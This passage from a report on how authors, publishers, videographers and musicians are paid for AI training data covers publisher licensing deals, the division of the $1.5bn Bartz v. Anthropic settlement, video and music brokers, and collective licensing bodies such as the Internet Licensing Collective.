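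Wiley's AI licensing income also appears to be shifting from books to journals. In the year to April 2026, AI licensing revenue fell in the division that sells textbooks and professional books but helped raise revenue in the division that publishes journals, according to the results announcement. If this shift is real, a shrinking share of the income comes from work whose authors have a royalty clause. Some of the journal income may go to the learned societies that own many of the titles, but Wiley has not said how much.

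Cambridge University Press asked its authors for permission, and the trade blog The New Publishing Standard reported that it promised them fair payment and proper attribution. Attribution may matter more to an academic than a small royalty, since citations count towards promotion. Like Taylor & Francis and Wiley, Cambridge has not published what its authors have received.

| Publisher | Did it ask authors? | Basis of payment | Paid to each author |
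|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins | Yes, for each title | Separate addendum, half the fee | $2,500 |
| Taylor & Francis | Not to the Authors Guild's knowledge | Royalties under existing contracts | Undisclosed |
| Wiley | No, and it offers no opt-out | Royalties under existing contracts | Undisclosed |
| Cambridge | Yes, about 20,000 authors | New permission, with a promise of fair payment | Undisclosed |

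### What one book or article earns

Wiley's Nexus service, which licenses other publishers' work to AI developers, gives a rough idea of what a book earns in a bulk deal. On the June 2026 call, Kissner said that Nexus had 41 publishers, with nearly 100,000 book titles between them as well as journals and videos, and had generated $19m of licensing revenue during the year.

Dividing $19m by 100,000 titles gives $190 a title. Part of the money was probably for journals and videos, which would lower the average for books. But buyers may have taken only some of the titles, and those would then have earned more. The $19m could also be only the part of its customers' payments that Wiley keeps.

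Nexus adds an intermediary between the developer and the author. Wiley presumably takes a cut, which it has not disclosed, and the author's publisher and the author split the rest. Some academic presses offer authors 25 percent for AI licences, according to the Authors Guild's *AI Licensing for Authors*, and 10 percent is a common royalty on academic books. Ignoring Wiley's cut, an author would get $47.50 at 25 percent and $19 at 10 percent.

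An article would earn its authors even less. Emerald, a publisher that Wiley bought in 2026, has an archive of about 500,000 older items. If a developer paid $10m, roughly Microsoft's initial fee to Taylor & Francis, for an archive of that size, each item would bring in $20. If journals paid a 10 percent royalty, four co-authors would share $2, or 50 cents each.

| Work | Fee per work | Author's rate | Author receives |
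|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins book | $5,000 | 50% | $2,500 |
| Average Nexus book | $190 | 25% | $47.50 |
| Average Nexus book | $190 | 10% | $19 |
| Article in a hypothetical $10m deal | $20 | 10% | $2 |
| The same article on normal journal terms | $20 | None | $0 |

The HarperCollins author gets 53 times as much as the Nexus author with a 25 percent share. The HarperCollins author's share is twice as large, and the rest of the difference comes from the higher price per title. Even if the Nexus author got all $190, the HarperCollins author would get 13 times as much.

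The low price may also explain why bulk sellers prefer not to ask authors. If contacting an author and recording the answer takes half an hour of an employee's time, at $40 an hour, it costs $20, more than an author on 10 percent would earn from the licence. At $5,000 a title, the same $20 would be 0.4 percent of the price.

The bulk sellers may have paid authors as much in total as HarperCollins has. If half of Wiley's $112m came from books with a 15 percent royalty, the books' authors have shared about $8.4m. That is slightly more than the total that 3,000 HarperCollins authors would have received, though it would be spread over far more books.

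### Who holds the right to license a book for training

Hardly any publishing contract signed before 2023 mentions AI training, so publishers and authors argue from clauses written for other purposes. In its statement on AI licensing, the Authors Guild says that a trade contract gives the publisher the right to publish the book in print, electronic and often audio form, along with "subsidiary rights" to license versions that people read, such as translations and extracts. Most contracts reserve all other rights to the author. The Guild argues that training is neither publishing nor a readable version of the book, and that the right to license it therefore stays with the author.

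Some publishers reply that the "other electronic rights" or "other digital rights" in their contracts cover the copies a developer makes for training. The Guild disagrees, and adds that even if these rights did cover training, such clauses usually require the publisher to consult the author or get approval before granting a licence.

American courts decided similar disputes over e-books based on each contract's wording. In 2001 a federal judge refused to stop the startup RosettaBooks from selling e-books of titles whose authors had given Random House the right to publish them "in book form". In 2014 another judge ruled for HarperCollins over the children's novel *Julie of the Wolves*, because its 1971 contract covered electronic means "now known or hereafter invented", though the clause also required the author's consent. Courts may well treat AI training the same way, although training is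 less like publishing than selling an e-book is, since nobody reads the copy.

Rasenberger sees HarperCollins's decision to seek permission as recognition that the right belongs to the author. HarperCollins said only that authors have a choice, and it has agreed that the deal sets no precedent. That agreement protects authors from having the 50 percent split treated as standard, but it also leaves HarperCollins free to argue later that it never needed to ask.

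Academic authors have a weaker case because some of their contracts transfer the whole copyright. The Guild accepts that these authors legally keep only the rights their contract reserves. It calls licensing their work without permission unethical, but that objection gives them no claim in court.

The other dispute is over the author's share. The Authors Guild thinks 75 to 85 percent is fair in most deals, which on a HarperCollins title would be $3,750 to $4,250 instead of $2,500. The publisher would keep the equivalent of an agent's fee, plus the cost of extra work such as preparing files. According to the Australian Society of Authors, which sided with the Guild, HarperCollins defended its half by citing the work of brokering the deal and preparing the files.

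HarperCollins's work probably doesn't justify half the fee. It already has electronic files of most of its books, and the cost of negotiating with Microsoft is spread over every title. If 3,000 books took part, its half was $7.5m, and a 20 percent share would still have brought it $3m. But it found a buyer that few authors could have reached alone, and Microsoft was unlikely to negotiate with thousands of writers separately. Authors who turned down the 50 percent share had no obvious way to sell the same right for more.

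Literary agents worry about the precedent because of what happened with e-books. Publishers decided early to pay authors 25 percent of the publisher's e-book receipts, and that rate soon became standard. Publishers Weekly reported that the agents' association reminded its members of this when the HarperCollins offer appeared. Authors signing new contracts can settle the question of AI licensing in advance, and the Guild released model clauses in April 2026, according to Writeo.

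### Whether the income will last

Woahn, writing on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, argues that training will never become a broad, recurring source of income for publishers. He reasons that a developer pays once for a copy of the archive, but the content is useful every time a model draws on it to answer a question, so publishers should charge for that access. He has an interest in this conclusion because he co-founded Cashmere, a company that helps publishers sell it.

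Wiley's accounts partly support him. Its recurring AI revenue rose from about $1m to $8m in the year to April 2026, and Kissner expected it to double or triple the following year and total AI revenue to pass $50m. If the total ends up only slightly above $50m, non-recurring AI revenue will fall from $41m to between $26m and $34m.

Revenue from training deals is also irregular. Wiley earned $29m from AI licensing in the quarter to July 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025), but only $20m in the next three quarters combined. In the quarter to July 2026 it earned $14m, according to Hershberger's *Fewer AI Licenses Drive Wiley to a Soft Quarter* (2026). Royalties for authors paid a percentage would rise and fall in the same way.

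But training fees can recur. Wiley sells training content to four developers of language models, and Kissner said most of them were repeat customers. A publisher that keeps producing new books and articles has more to sell each year, unlike an author with a single old book.

The first three-year HarperCollins licences expire around the end of 2027, which will give authors some evidence of whether the developer will renew. The Australian Society of Authors doubts that it will have any reason to once its model has learned from the books, in which case $2,500 is all an author will receive. A developer that trains its next model from scratch would need the books again, but it may have a cheaper way to get them. Court documents in a US lawsuit accuse Apple of expanding a project to buy and scan printed books after finding this cheaper than licensing e-books, according to The Bookseller's *Apple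 accused of scanning physical books for AI training*.

Woahn describes three ways to charge for use. One is a usage fee, like the one Amazon pays Reach. Another is "bring your own license," under which a university can use an AI product to read journals it already subscribes to. Wiley has such an arrangement with Perplexity. The third is licensing on demand, which lets a user who finds a useful source buy access on the spot. Publishers are still developing it.

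Charging for use would help publishers more reliably than authors. The "bring your own license" model may protect a publisher's subscriptions, but it brings in no new fee for an author to share. A usage fee would bring in new money. Woahn cites Spotify and YouTube as encouraging precedents, but a reader replied that they have had mixed financial results for artists.

Part of Wiley's recurring income comes from subscriptions that feed its content to companies' AI systems. Each subscription typically costs a six-figure sum a year. Of the 19 subscribers in June 2026, 12 were in the life sciences, where much of the valuable material is in journal articles. Article authors would need a royalty clause to receive any of this money, and few have one.

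## The Anthropic settlement over pirated books

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and agreed in *Bartz v. Anthropic* to pay $1.5bn to settle the claims of the authors and publishers who owned them. The payment is not a licence fee and gives Anthropic no permission to use the books in future. But it is the largest payment by an AI developer to authors for which the division of the money is public, and more than twice the $677.3m that Jia and colleagues counted in licensing deals with a disclosed price. The court record lists the total, each deduction and the number of books among which the rest is divided.

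### What Anthropic is paying for

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. According to Publishers Weekly, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent digital library was not. He left the piracy claims for a jury. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025) reports that Anthropic said it faced "inordinate pressure" to settle, because a trial could have cost more than $1tn in damages. The two sides agreed to settle for $1.5bn in August 2025.

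The settlement, about $3,000 a book, is better understood as payment for piracy than as a value for AI training data, although *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) calls it the first such value recognised by a court. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer may buy a book and train on it without a licence, and the author gets the ordinary royalty on a new copy or nothing on a second-hand one. Alsup remarked that Anthropic could have bought hard copies for as little as $1.

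Anthropic has also stated that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any model it released commercially, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). If so, authors are being paid because Anthropic kept the copies, not because it trained its commercial models on them.

In return for the money, authors and publishers give up only their claims over how Anthropic acquired and copied listed books up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over later conduct or over text that Claude produces. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and the copies it made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them.

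### From $1.5bn to one author's payment

Alsup has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. The amounts below come from *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a post on Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about scams and bad contracts. The last column shows each amount divided by the number of books claimed, 440,490.

| | Amount | Per claimed book |
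|---|---|---|
| Settlement | $1,500m | $3,405 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.56m | $231 |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2.64m | $6 |
| Reserve for administration | $18.22m | $41 |
| Awards to the three lead authors | $45,000 | 10 cents |
| Left for claimants | $1,377.5m | $3,127 |

An author who splits the payment equally with a publisher gets about $1,564. The final amount could be slightly higher, because the fund earns interest and the parties expect to distribute any money left over.

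The lawyers first asked for 20 percent of the fund and later for 12.5 percent, or $187.5m. Martínez-Olguín gave them about 6.8 percent, or $101.56m, and held back a tenth of that until they account for how the money was distributed. The reduction from $187.5m added about $195 to each book's payment, or about $98 to the share of an author who splits it equally.

If authors and publishers split the payment for every claimed book equally, authors receive $688.8m, or 46 percent of what Anthropic paid. That is more than double Shutterstock's 20 percent and close to the half that HarperCollins offered its authors. The true share could be higher or lower, because some authors keep the whole payment for a book and others get a tenth of it. If 10 percent of the books belonged entirely to their authors, 20 percent were textbooks whose authors got a tenth, and the rest were split equally, authors would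 receive 43 percent of the $1.5bn. Those proportions are invented, but the result suggests that the estimate does not depend heavily on the mix.

The fund pays the same for every book, whether it is a picture book or a history that took ten years to write. As at Shutterstock, this favours people with many works.

### Why publishers get half

When Alsup allowed the case to go ahead as a class action, he included "everyone who owns the specific copyright interest in play". Publishers qualified because they usually hold the exclusive right to publish a book. The lawyers needed a way to divide each payment between the author and publisher without reading hundreds of thousands of contracts. They proposed an equal split as the default for general and university press books still under contract. They based it on a common clause in publishing contracts under which author and publisher share equally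 whatever they recover from infringers. Either side can claim a different percentage if the contract supports it. If they cannot agree, a court-appointed "Special Master", Theodore K. Cheng, decides.

The Next Web's *Bloomsbury among publishers in line for payout from Anthropic’s $1.5bn copyright settlement* reports that Bloomsbury, the British publisher of the Harry Potter books, told the stock market that 14,087 of its titles were on the list. At $1,500 a title, Bloomsbury's half would come to about $21m if it splits the payment for every title equally with the author and all the titles were claimed. Its authors would together get the same amount, but an author with one title would get about $1,564.

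Many authors resent this. They argue that piracy and AI training hurt them more than anyone else, and that a publisher shouldn't profit from the theft of a book it did not write. One author complained that their first publisher had made three of their books ineligible by failing to register the copyrights, and would still take half of the payment for the two it did register.

The case for the publishers is that they own part of the right that Anthropic infringed and that their contracts usually provide for an equal split. A reader of Writer Beware added that half is far more than authors earn from an ordinary royalty. The contract argument is fairly strong, since the Authors Guild itself says that most trade contracts cover how such money is divided. But the Guild describes those clauses as applying when author and publisher cooperate in a lawsuit, and three authors brought this one. More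 than 170 publishers later helped by supplying contact details for rightsholders.

Textbook authors do worse, because the equal split does not apply by default to educational works. Educational publishers often own the whole copyright, and their contracts rarely mention money recovered from infringers. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) explains that many of these publishers therefore claim that the ordinary royalty rate applies. An author with a 10 percent royalty would get $313 a book. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that, according to authors, Wiley and Pearson were claiming between 75 and 90 percent.

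Wiley also counts its *For Dummies* guides as educational. In a comment on the blog, a *For Dummies* author quoted the company's explanation, which was that the books are instructive and that Wiley made a "substantial editorial and production investment" in them. The author replied that the settlement defines educational works by the markets where they are sold, and that ordinary bookshops sell *For Dummies*. The author's reading of the definition seems better, and for someone with a 10 percent royalty the difference is about $1,250 a title.

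At least one publisher is giving its share to writers who had no legal claim to it. Wizards of the Coast, the Hasbro company behind *Dungeons & Dragons*, owns about 400 of the listed books outright because it commissioned them under contracts that made it the legal author. It is passing the whole payment, about $1.2m, to the writers, according to Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026) and Faisal.

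### Who gets nothing

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies, but the list of eligible books has 482,460 titles. Some of the difference is duplicates, and much of the rest is books whose owners had not registered the copyright with the US Copyright Office in time. To be eligible, a book had to be registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Many foreign authors never register in the United States, and many American authors leave registration to their publishers.

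Owners of books not on the settlement's list keep their right to sue. For an unregistered book that right may be worth little, because US law allows fixed "statutory" damages only if the owner registered before the infringement or soon after publication. Otherwise, the owner has to prove an actual loss, which could be as small as the price of one copy.

Nobody claimed 41,970 of the listed books, about 9 percent. The Authors Guild's *Slides from Anthropic Settlement What Authors Should Know* (2025) explain that the settlement returns nothing to Anthropic, so the money for those books goes to the other claimants. If every book had been claimed, each would have earned $2,855. The unclaimed books add about $272 to the payment for each claimed book.

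The administrator sent notices to nearly 595,000 potential claimants and reached rightsholders for 99.5 percent of the books. Those rightsholders include publishers, so the share of authors who heard about the money may be lower. Several writers commented on Writer Beware that their publishers had never contacted them. An author who missed the deadline can still receive a share if the publisher's claim names them, but forfeits it if the administrator can't reach them or they don't respond.

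### Whether $3,000 a book was enough

In May 2026 Martínez-Olguín delayed her approval to hear more about the concerns of objectors, who called the payments a "pittance" and the lawyers' fees far too high, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval* (2026). US law allows up to $150,000 a book for wilful infringement, and $3,000 is 2 percent of that.

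Martínez-Olguín overruled the objections. She noted that $3,000 is four times $750, the minimum for ordinary infringement and the most common award in copyright cases. She also weighed the risk of a trial. A jury could have found for Anthropic, and a verdict of many billions might not have survived an appeal, because courts limit very large totals of statutory damages. At the preliminary hearing, the authors' lawyer, Justin Nelson, had also said that Alsup could have broken up the class at any point, leaving each author to sue alone.

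Whether the authors did well depends on what they could have expected at trial. The most a jury can award without finding wilful infringement is $30,000 a book. Ignoring legal costs and years of delay, a trial was worth more than the settlement if the chance of collecting that sum was above about 10 percent. That was plausible, because Alsup had already rejected Anthropic's main defence for the pirated copies. But at $30,000 a book the total would have been $14.5bn, and Martínez-Olguín thought an appeal court might cut a verdict of that kind.

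The objectors were probably right that Anthropic could have paid more. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) puts Anthropic's November 19, 2026 public offering at $81.3bn, and the settlement is less than 2 percent of that. But neither side could count on this money in August 2025.

About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own suits against Anthropic, and their results will be the best evidence of whether the class settled too cheaply. They will also have to pay their lawyers. Writer Beware reports that one company recruiting authors for separate lawsuits against AI developers, together with its law firms, takes 35 percent plus expenses. At that rate, an author would need to win more than $4,800 a book to end up with $3,127.

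### The appeals and the first payments

Two of the three notices of appeal filed in August 2026 came from law firms that wanted a share of the attorney fees, according to *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026). One group of firms had represented the publishers and received no fees. Under the settlement agreement, an appeal about fees alone does not delay payments to authors and publishers, according to *Publishers’ Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026) on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

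The third notice was more serious. A class member whose objection had failed challenged the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the fees. She filed on August 31 but not in the proper form, and the court told her to file again. A valid appeal on those grounds could have delayed everyone's money for a long time, but payments went ahead in November.

The first instalment, $2,203.56 a book, began reaching claimants in the week of November 23, 2026, Entangled Text reports. An equal split gives author and publisher $1,101.78 each. UC Press' *Anthropic settlement* tells the press's authors that the settlement administrator pays them directly. That makes it hard for a publisher to set an author's share against an advance that the book never earned back.

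The first instalment to claimants was about 70 percent of the total because Anthropic had not finished paying into the fund. In August, Pawlak (2026) reported in *Bartz v Anthropic* that the company would be paying into it in instalments until September 2027. Anthropic's stock market listing brought the last $450m forward to about December 19, 2026, and the administrator will pay claimants the remainder after that.

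Owners who disagree about how to split the payment for a book have to wait for it. When the administrator sent out claim summaries in September, many authors found that publishers had claimed half or all of the money for books whose rights had returned to the author years earlier. The Authors Guild says that an author who regained the rights before August 10, 2022, the later of Anthropic's two download dates, should get the full payment, depending on the contract. Other publishers had claimed 100 percent of the payment for books still in print. HarperCollins and Kensington corrected their claims, and several publishers blamed mistakes in bulk forms. Writer Beware reported in November that staff had to review every correction by hand, and that some authors kept finding the same errors when they logged back in.

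Faisal reports that many publishers are still contesting authors' shares for out-of-print books. Neither side gets any money for a disputed book until they agree or the Special Master decides. A publisher with thousands of undisputed titles can wait, but an author with one book may prefer $1,564 soon to $3,127 at some unknown date, even if entitled to the full amount. In September a company was already emailing authors offers of up to $1,500 a book for their claims.

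## Video and music makers who sell training data directly or through brokers

Videographers can charge AI developers for unpublished footage before handing it over, because web crawlers can't reach it, whereas Anthropic paid authors only after taking their books. Since 2024, developers have been buying unpublished footage by the minute, and musicians have begun licensing recordings by the track. These creators sign agreements written for AI training, usually with a broker, a company that collects material from many owners and sells it to developers.

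### What developers pay for video

Adobe started buying clips for its video generator in the spring of 2024. It offered photographers and artists in its network $120 for videos of people walking or showing joy or anger, according to Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Is Buying Videos for $3 Per Minute to Build AI Model* (2024). ZDNET's *Adobe is buying videos to train its new AI tool* reports that the $120 paid for 40 to 45 minutes of footage, and that Adobe also wanted shots of hands, feet and ears, which AI often draws badly. Adobe paid up to $7.25 a minute for some clips, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Will Buy Your Videos for Up to $7.25 Per Minute* (2024).

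By January 2025, companies including OpenAI, Google and the video startup Moonvalley were paying hundreds of creators $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished footage, according to a Bloomberg report carried in South China Morning Post's *The AI video arms race*. Drone shots, 3D animation and 4K video sold for more. Ordinary unused footage sold for $1 to $2 a minute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Google are buying YouTubers' unpublished videos*.

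The price range is now much wider. Chris Keevil, whose company Versos AI prepares video libraries for sale to developers, told Kelly in 2026 that prices run from 30 cents a minute to $50 for a 30-second clip, or $100 a minute. The price depends on how specific the request is, how detailed a description the buyer wants with each clip, how well the footage is shot and how scarce it is. A buyer might ask for any television series with file names attached, or for thousands of hours of hands tying shoes, probably to train robots. Part of the $100 a minute pays for finding and labelling the clips, so the person who filmed them would not receive all of it.

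| When | Price per minute | For what |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | About $3 | Everyday actions and emotions, bought by Adobe |
| January 2025 | $1 to $4 | Unpublished creators' footage |
| 2025 | $0.75 to $3 | Footage sold through the broker Troveo |
| 2026 | $0.30 to $100 | From bulk video to rare, labelled clips |

### What brokers pay out and what they keep

Troveo, based in Texas, is the best-documented video broker. By May 2026 it had paid content owners more than $20m and held over eight million hours of licensed video, according to IT Brief Australia's *Troveo expands AI data platform into five categories* (2026). That averages about $2.50 per hour of video held, or four cents a minute. This is far below the quoted prices, probably because much of the library has never sold.

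The payouts are also uneven. *The AI boom is turning old content into cash cows for creators* (Jones, 2025) reports that a handful of creators had each received more than $1m. If there were five, they received at least a quarter of everything Troveo had paid by the following May. Peter Hollens, an a cappella singer, made $33,000 in a year from 1,000 hours of old videos, or 55 cents a minute, and expected to earn more from this than from YouTube advertising. Kameron Buckner, who posts legal tips, signed up in June 2025 and had earned nothing by the end of October.

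Troveo does not publish its commission. It also declines to estimate earnings until it has processed the footage, according to its *Powerhouse*, which answers creators' questions before they sign. Creators keep ownership of their material and receive a payment each time Troveo licenses it. But they give Troveo exclusive rights to sell it for AI training and can withdraw it only when the contract ends, which may take three years, according to Merca2.0's *Influencers make a lot of money by selling videos to train AI*. Until then, they cannot sell it for AI training through a broker that pays more.

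Two other intermediaries do disclose their split. CuriosityStream, a documentary streaming service, pays other owners half of the AI fees for the 1.7 million hours it distributes for them, Streaming Media reports. Sinima, a video-hosting platform that opened to the public in October 2026, lets creators keep 85 percent, according to gen-ai.news' *Worried About AI Training on Your Videos?* (2026).

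Sinima also values eligible footage at $4,000 to $7,500 an hour. Such prices exist for some clips, since the top of Keevil's range equals $6,000 an hour, but Sinima's lowest figure is about 120 times what Hollens received. Sinima's valuation is best treated as advertising until the company publishes some sales.

### What 100 hours of unused footage earns

A creator with 100 hours of unused footage has 6,000 minutes to sell. The table shows what the creator would earn from one sale at each of three prices if the broker keeps 15 percent, as Sinima does, or half, as CuriosityStream does.

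| Price per minute | Developer pays | Creator gets 85% | Creator gets 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $1,800 | $1,530 | $900 |
| $1 | $6,000 | $5,100 | $3,000 |
| $4 | $24,000 | $20,400 | $12,000 |

The most realistic price for ordinary material is probably $1. At Hollens's rate, 100 hours would bring in $3,300, which falls within the $1 row.

Filming is expensive by comparison. If a freelancer values their time at $50 an hour and needs two hours of work for each hour of usable footage, 100 hours of footage cost $10,000 before equipment and travel. A single sale at $1 a minute recovers 30 to 51 percent of that, depending on the broker. To break even on one sale, the freelancer would need about $1.96 a minute with the cheaper broker and $3.33 with the more expensive one. Filming for this market makes sense only if the freelancer already has an order or has a good chance of selling the same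 footage several times.

Leftover footage is different because a client or revenue from a published video has already paid for the shoot. If the creator spends 20 hours finding the drives, checking the rights and sending the files, a sale at $1 a minute pays $150 to $255 per hour of work. But if the footage earns only the average hourly rate for Troveo's library, the creator gets $250 in total, or $12.50 per hour of work.

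A hundred hours may also be too little to interest a developer directly. In March 2025 buyers wanted collections of at least 1,000 hours, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *How Creators Are Licensing Their Content to Train AI* (2025), which summarises a Variety article. Small collections therefore need a broker to pool them. According to the same source, buyers had less use for videos of someone talking to the camera. But Jared Brick, who produces such videos for business clients, sold 900 hours through Troveo at 80 to 90 cents a minute, according to a New York Post article quoted on his company's site, Brick House Media's *Time to 'Check Your Assets'*.

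### YouTube's setting comes without payment

YouTube lets creators permit outside companies to train AI on their videos. The setting is off by default, and a creator can allow every company or choose from a list, which at launch included OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train*. The permission covers all eligible videos on the channel. YouTube may then share a video with the chosen companies if everyone else with rights in it has also agreed.

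YouTube tells creators in *Your content & third-party training* that it "isn't facilitating payments" at present. Creators can still negotiate a fee with developers, but a creator who turns on the third-party training setting first has given away the permission they would be selling. It would be safer to agree a price with one company and then allow only that company.

Few large creators seem interested. Jones reports that Reed Duchscher, a talent manager, discussed the setting with about 50 creators and managers and found none interested, though he had also negotiated about five Troveo deals worth tens of thousands of dollars each. YouTube claimed strong interest but gave no numbers.

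Google trains its Veo video generator on YouTube videos without paying creators directly or letting them opt out. It was also among the companies buying unpublished footage in 2025, so it may have paid some creators a few dollars a minute for outtakes while training on their finished videos for free.

### Musicians who license through their distributor

Independent musicians mostly reach streaming services through a distributor, which uploads their recordings and collects the royalties. Some distributors now also offer to license the recordings to AI developers. On November 18, 2026, the distributor Symphonic announced that Sonilo, a startup that generates soundtracks for video, would train on recordings by musicians who opt in. The price and the number of musicians who have agreed are undisclosed, according to Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission*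 (2026).

Symphonic's standard AI programme pays artists 80 percent of the net revenue it collects, with no guaranteed minimum. Artists opt in for their whole account, so they can't license only some albums, and they can't freely opt out during the contract. Licences already sold can continue after the contract ends. Symphonic (2026) tells musicians that it might not select their music and that training may be impossible to reverse.

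An account-wide agreement is also risky for anyone who has used samples, bought beats or worked with other musicians, because the other rights holders may need to consent too. Symphonic keeps this licensing out of its ordinary distribution contract, so artists who do nothing are not included.

Symphonic's artists can also sell the same recordings through SourceAudio, a marketplace for licensed music, by joining datasets sold to several developers. In July, Sureel AI (2026) announced a partnership with Symphonic to track the use of songs in AI-generated music, which could let artists earn from what a model produces as well as from its training. The distributors Believe and TuneCore let artists opt in to an AI remix tool on Spotify, according to Hypebot.

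The few known prices are low. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list €0.30 to €2 a track for independent recordings that European music generators licensed in 2024. At those rates, a 12-track album would bring in €3.60 to €24, far less than a day in a recording studio usually costs. An artist on Symphonic's terms would keep €2.88 to €19.20 of that.

SourceAudio (2026) reported eight contracts worth nearly $10m a year and more than 14 million opted-in songs, which gives a similar price of about 70 cents a song per year before commissions. Songs in several datasets earn more, and others may earn nothing. SourceAudio says some catalogues make over $100,000 a year, which would take more than 140,000 songs at the average rate. It also shows rightsholders the price and terms of each deal, which Shutterstock does not do for its photographers.

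Only 16 percent of independent label members in Britain had begun exploring AI partnerships, according to a report commissioned by the record industry body BPI and covered in *Nearly 300 AI licensing deals are signed* (Wieduwilt, 2026).

### What the labels' deals with Suno and Udio promise artists

Suno and Udio generate complete songs, including vocals, from a text prompt. The three major record companies sued both in 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both startups the next month. The settlements came with licences for new services.

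The law firm Venable (2026) calls Udio's licensed service a "walled garden", in which fans can remix songs but can't export the results. Under Udio's agreement with Warner, artists who opt in receive credit and payment, according to Sacra's *Udio Warner Licensed AI Music Deal*. Warner also promised that its artists and songwriters would control whether Suno's new music uses their names, voices, likenesses or compositions.

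These promises do not clearly give artists a veto over training on their recordings, which the label usually owns or controls. In *Labels are quietly adding AI training rights to record contracts*, Wieduwilt (2026) reports that labels have been adding these rights and that some artists have won the right to approve individual uses, but not a licence for the label's whole catalogue. The Billboard investigation he describes also compared the public "opt-in" promise of Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, with the wording of Warner's contracts.

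The companies have not published what they receive or what share artists will get. In the negotiations, the labels pressed for a payment per play, as on streaming services, instead of a lump sum. Dividing such payments fairly requires working out which recordings influenced a generated song, a problem that Complete Music Update's *As FT says major labels are close to landmark AI licensing deals* raised before the settlements. If an artist has not yet earned back an advance, the label may put the artist's share toward that debt instead of paying it out.

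Songwriters may earn a larger share from AI licensing than from streaming. According to Musosoup, music publishers' agreements with Udio and Klay, another licensed startup, are meant to value songs and recordings equally. Streaming services pay several times as much for the recording as for the song.

### Why video makers can bargain, and why prices may fall

Video makers have an advantage over musicians because their best material is private. A song has to be public to earn streaming royalties, so a developer willing to risk a lawsuit can copy it, but the developer needs the owner's cooperation to get unpublished footage. Troveo's chief executive, Marty Pesis, promotes the company's library partly by saying that no model has trained on it before. Clear ownership also helps video makers sell, because a buyer worried about lawsuits can rely on a contract with the person who filmed the video.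 For that reason, published videos such as Hollens's can sell even though anyone can watch them.

This gives creators the power to refuse, but less power over the price. A developer that wants thousands of hours of people doing chores doesn't need any one creator's footage. Keevil says a small collection can have real leverage, and gives the example of 600 hours of well-shot mixed martial arts fights, which buyers seek out directly.

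Supply is growing faster than payments, at least at Troveo. In early 2025 it had spent about $5m on a million hours of video. By May 2026 its library had grown eightfold but total payouts only fourfold, so the average fell from about $5 an hour to $2.50. Some of the newer footage may not have had time to sell. Keevil expects videos on people's phones to become the largest source. GoPro already shares AI revenue with camera owners who opt in.

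Buyers may also end up with all the ordinary footage they need. Dan Levitt, of the talent agency Wasserman, expected in January 2025 that licensing would be profitable for a couple of years, according to ForkLog's *AI start-ups snap up creators' unreleased videos*. Keevil thinks demand will never end, though his business depends on it. Much of the demand he describes is for material that vloggers don't have, such as close-ups of surgery, films of industrial machinery or recordings from sensors on a worker's hands. Pesis says some content sells for $1,000 an hour, according to Media and the Machine's *This AI Company Has Paid Out $20M to Content Owners*. Prices for such specialised material could keep rising while those for leftover travel footage fall.

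## Collective licences that rightsholders join by choice

Troveo pools small video collections that no developer would negotiate for one at a time. A collective licence does the same for articles, books and songs. One body sells a single licence covering many rightsholders' works and divides the money among them. If a developer licensed 3,000 websites separately, and each contract took its lawyers ten hours at $200 an hour, it would spend $6m before paying for any content. A site whose articles would earn $100 a year would spend 20 years of that income on ten hours of a lawyer's time at the same rate.

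A collective also gives small owners some bargaining power. A developer loses almost nothing if one local news site refuses its terms, but it might notice if 3,000 sites refused together. Songwriters have licensed their work collectively for more than a century. A radio station buys one blanket licence from a society such as ASCAP instead of contacting every composer, which Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) calls "an almost impossible task" in many situations.

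A voluntary collective covers only the works of owners who join, unlike levies and licences imposed by law. Some arrangements are looser. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, negotiated a template contract with the image-generation startup Bria, and each member decides whether to sign it, according to Digiday. The template saves lawyers' time, but it gives members less bargaining power than a body that can withhold all its members' work.

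### The Internet Licensing Collective

The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), the most ambitious of the new bodies, is a nonprofit that calls itself publisher-led. Doug Leeds, who used to run the search site Ask.com, and Eckart Walther, a co-creator of the RSS web feed format, launched it in September 2025 as the RSL (Really Simple Licensing) Collective. It took its present name in November 2026. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes its claim to represent more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms.

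The project began with both a collective and a technical standard. Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* explains that a site can add licence terms to its robots.txt file, which tells web crawlers what they may visit. It can offer its pages free, ask for credit, or charge by subscription, by crawl or by use in an answer. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, so the collective has to find developers willing to pay.

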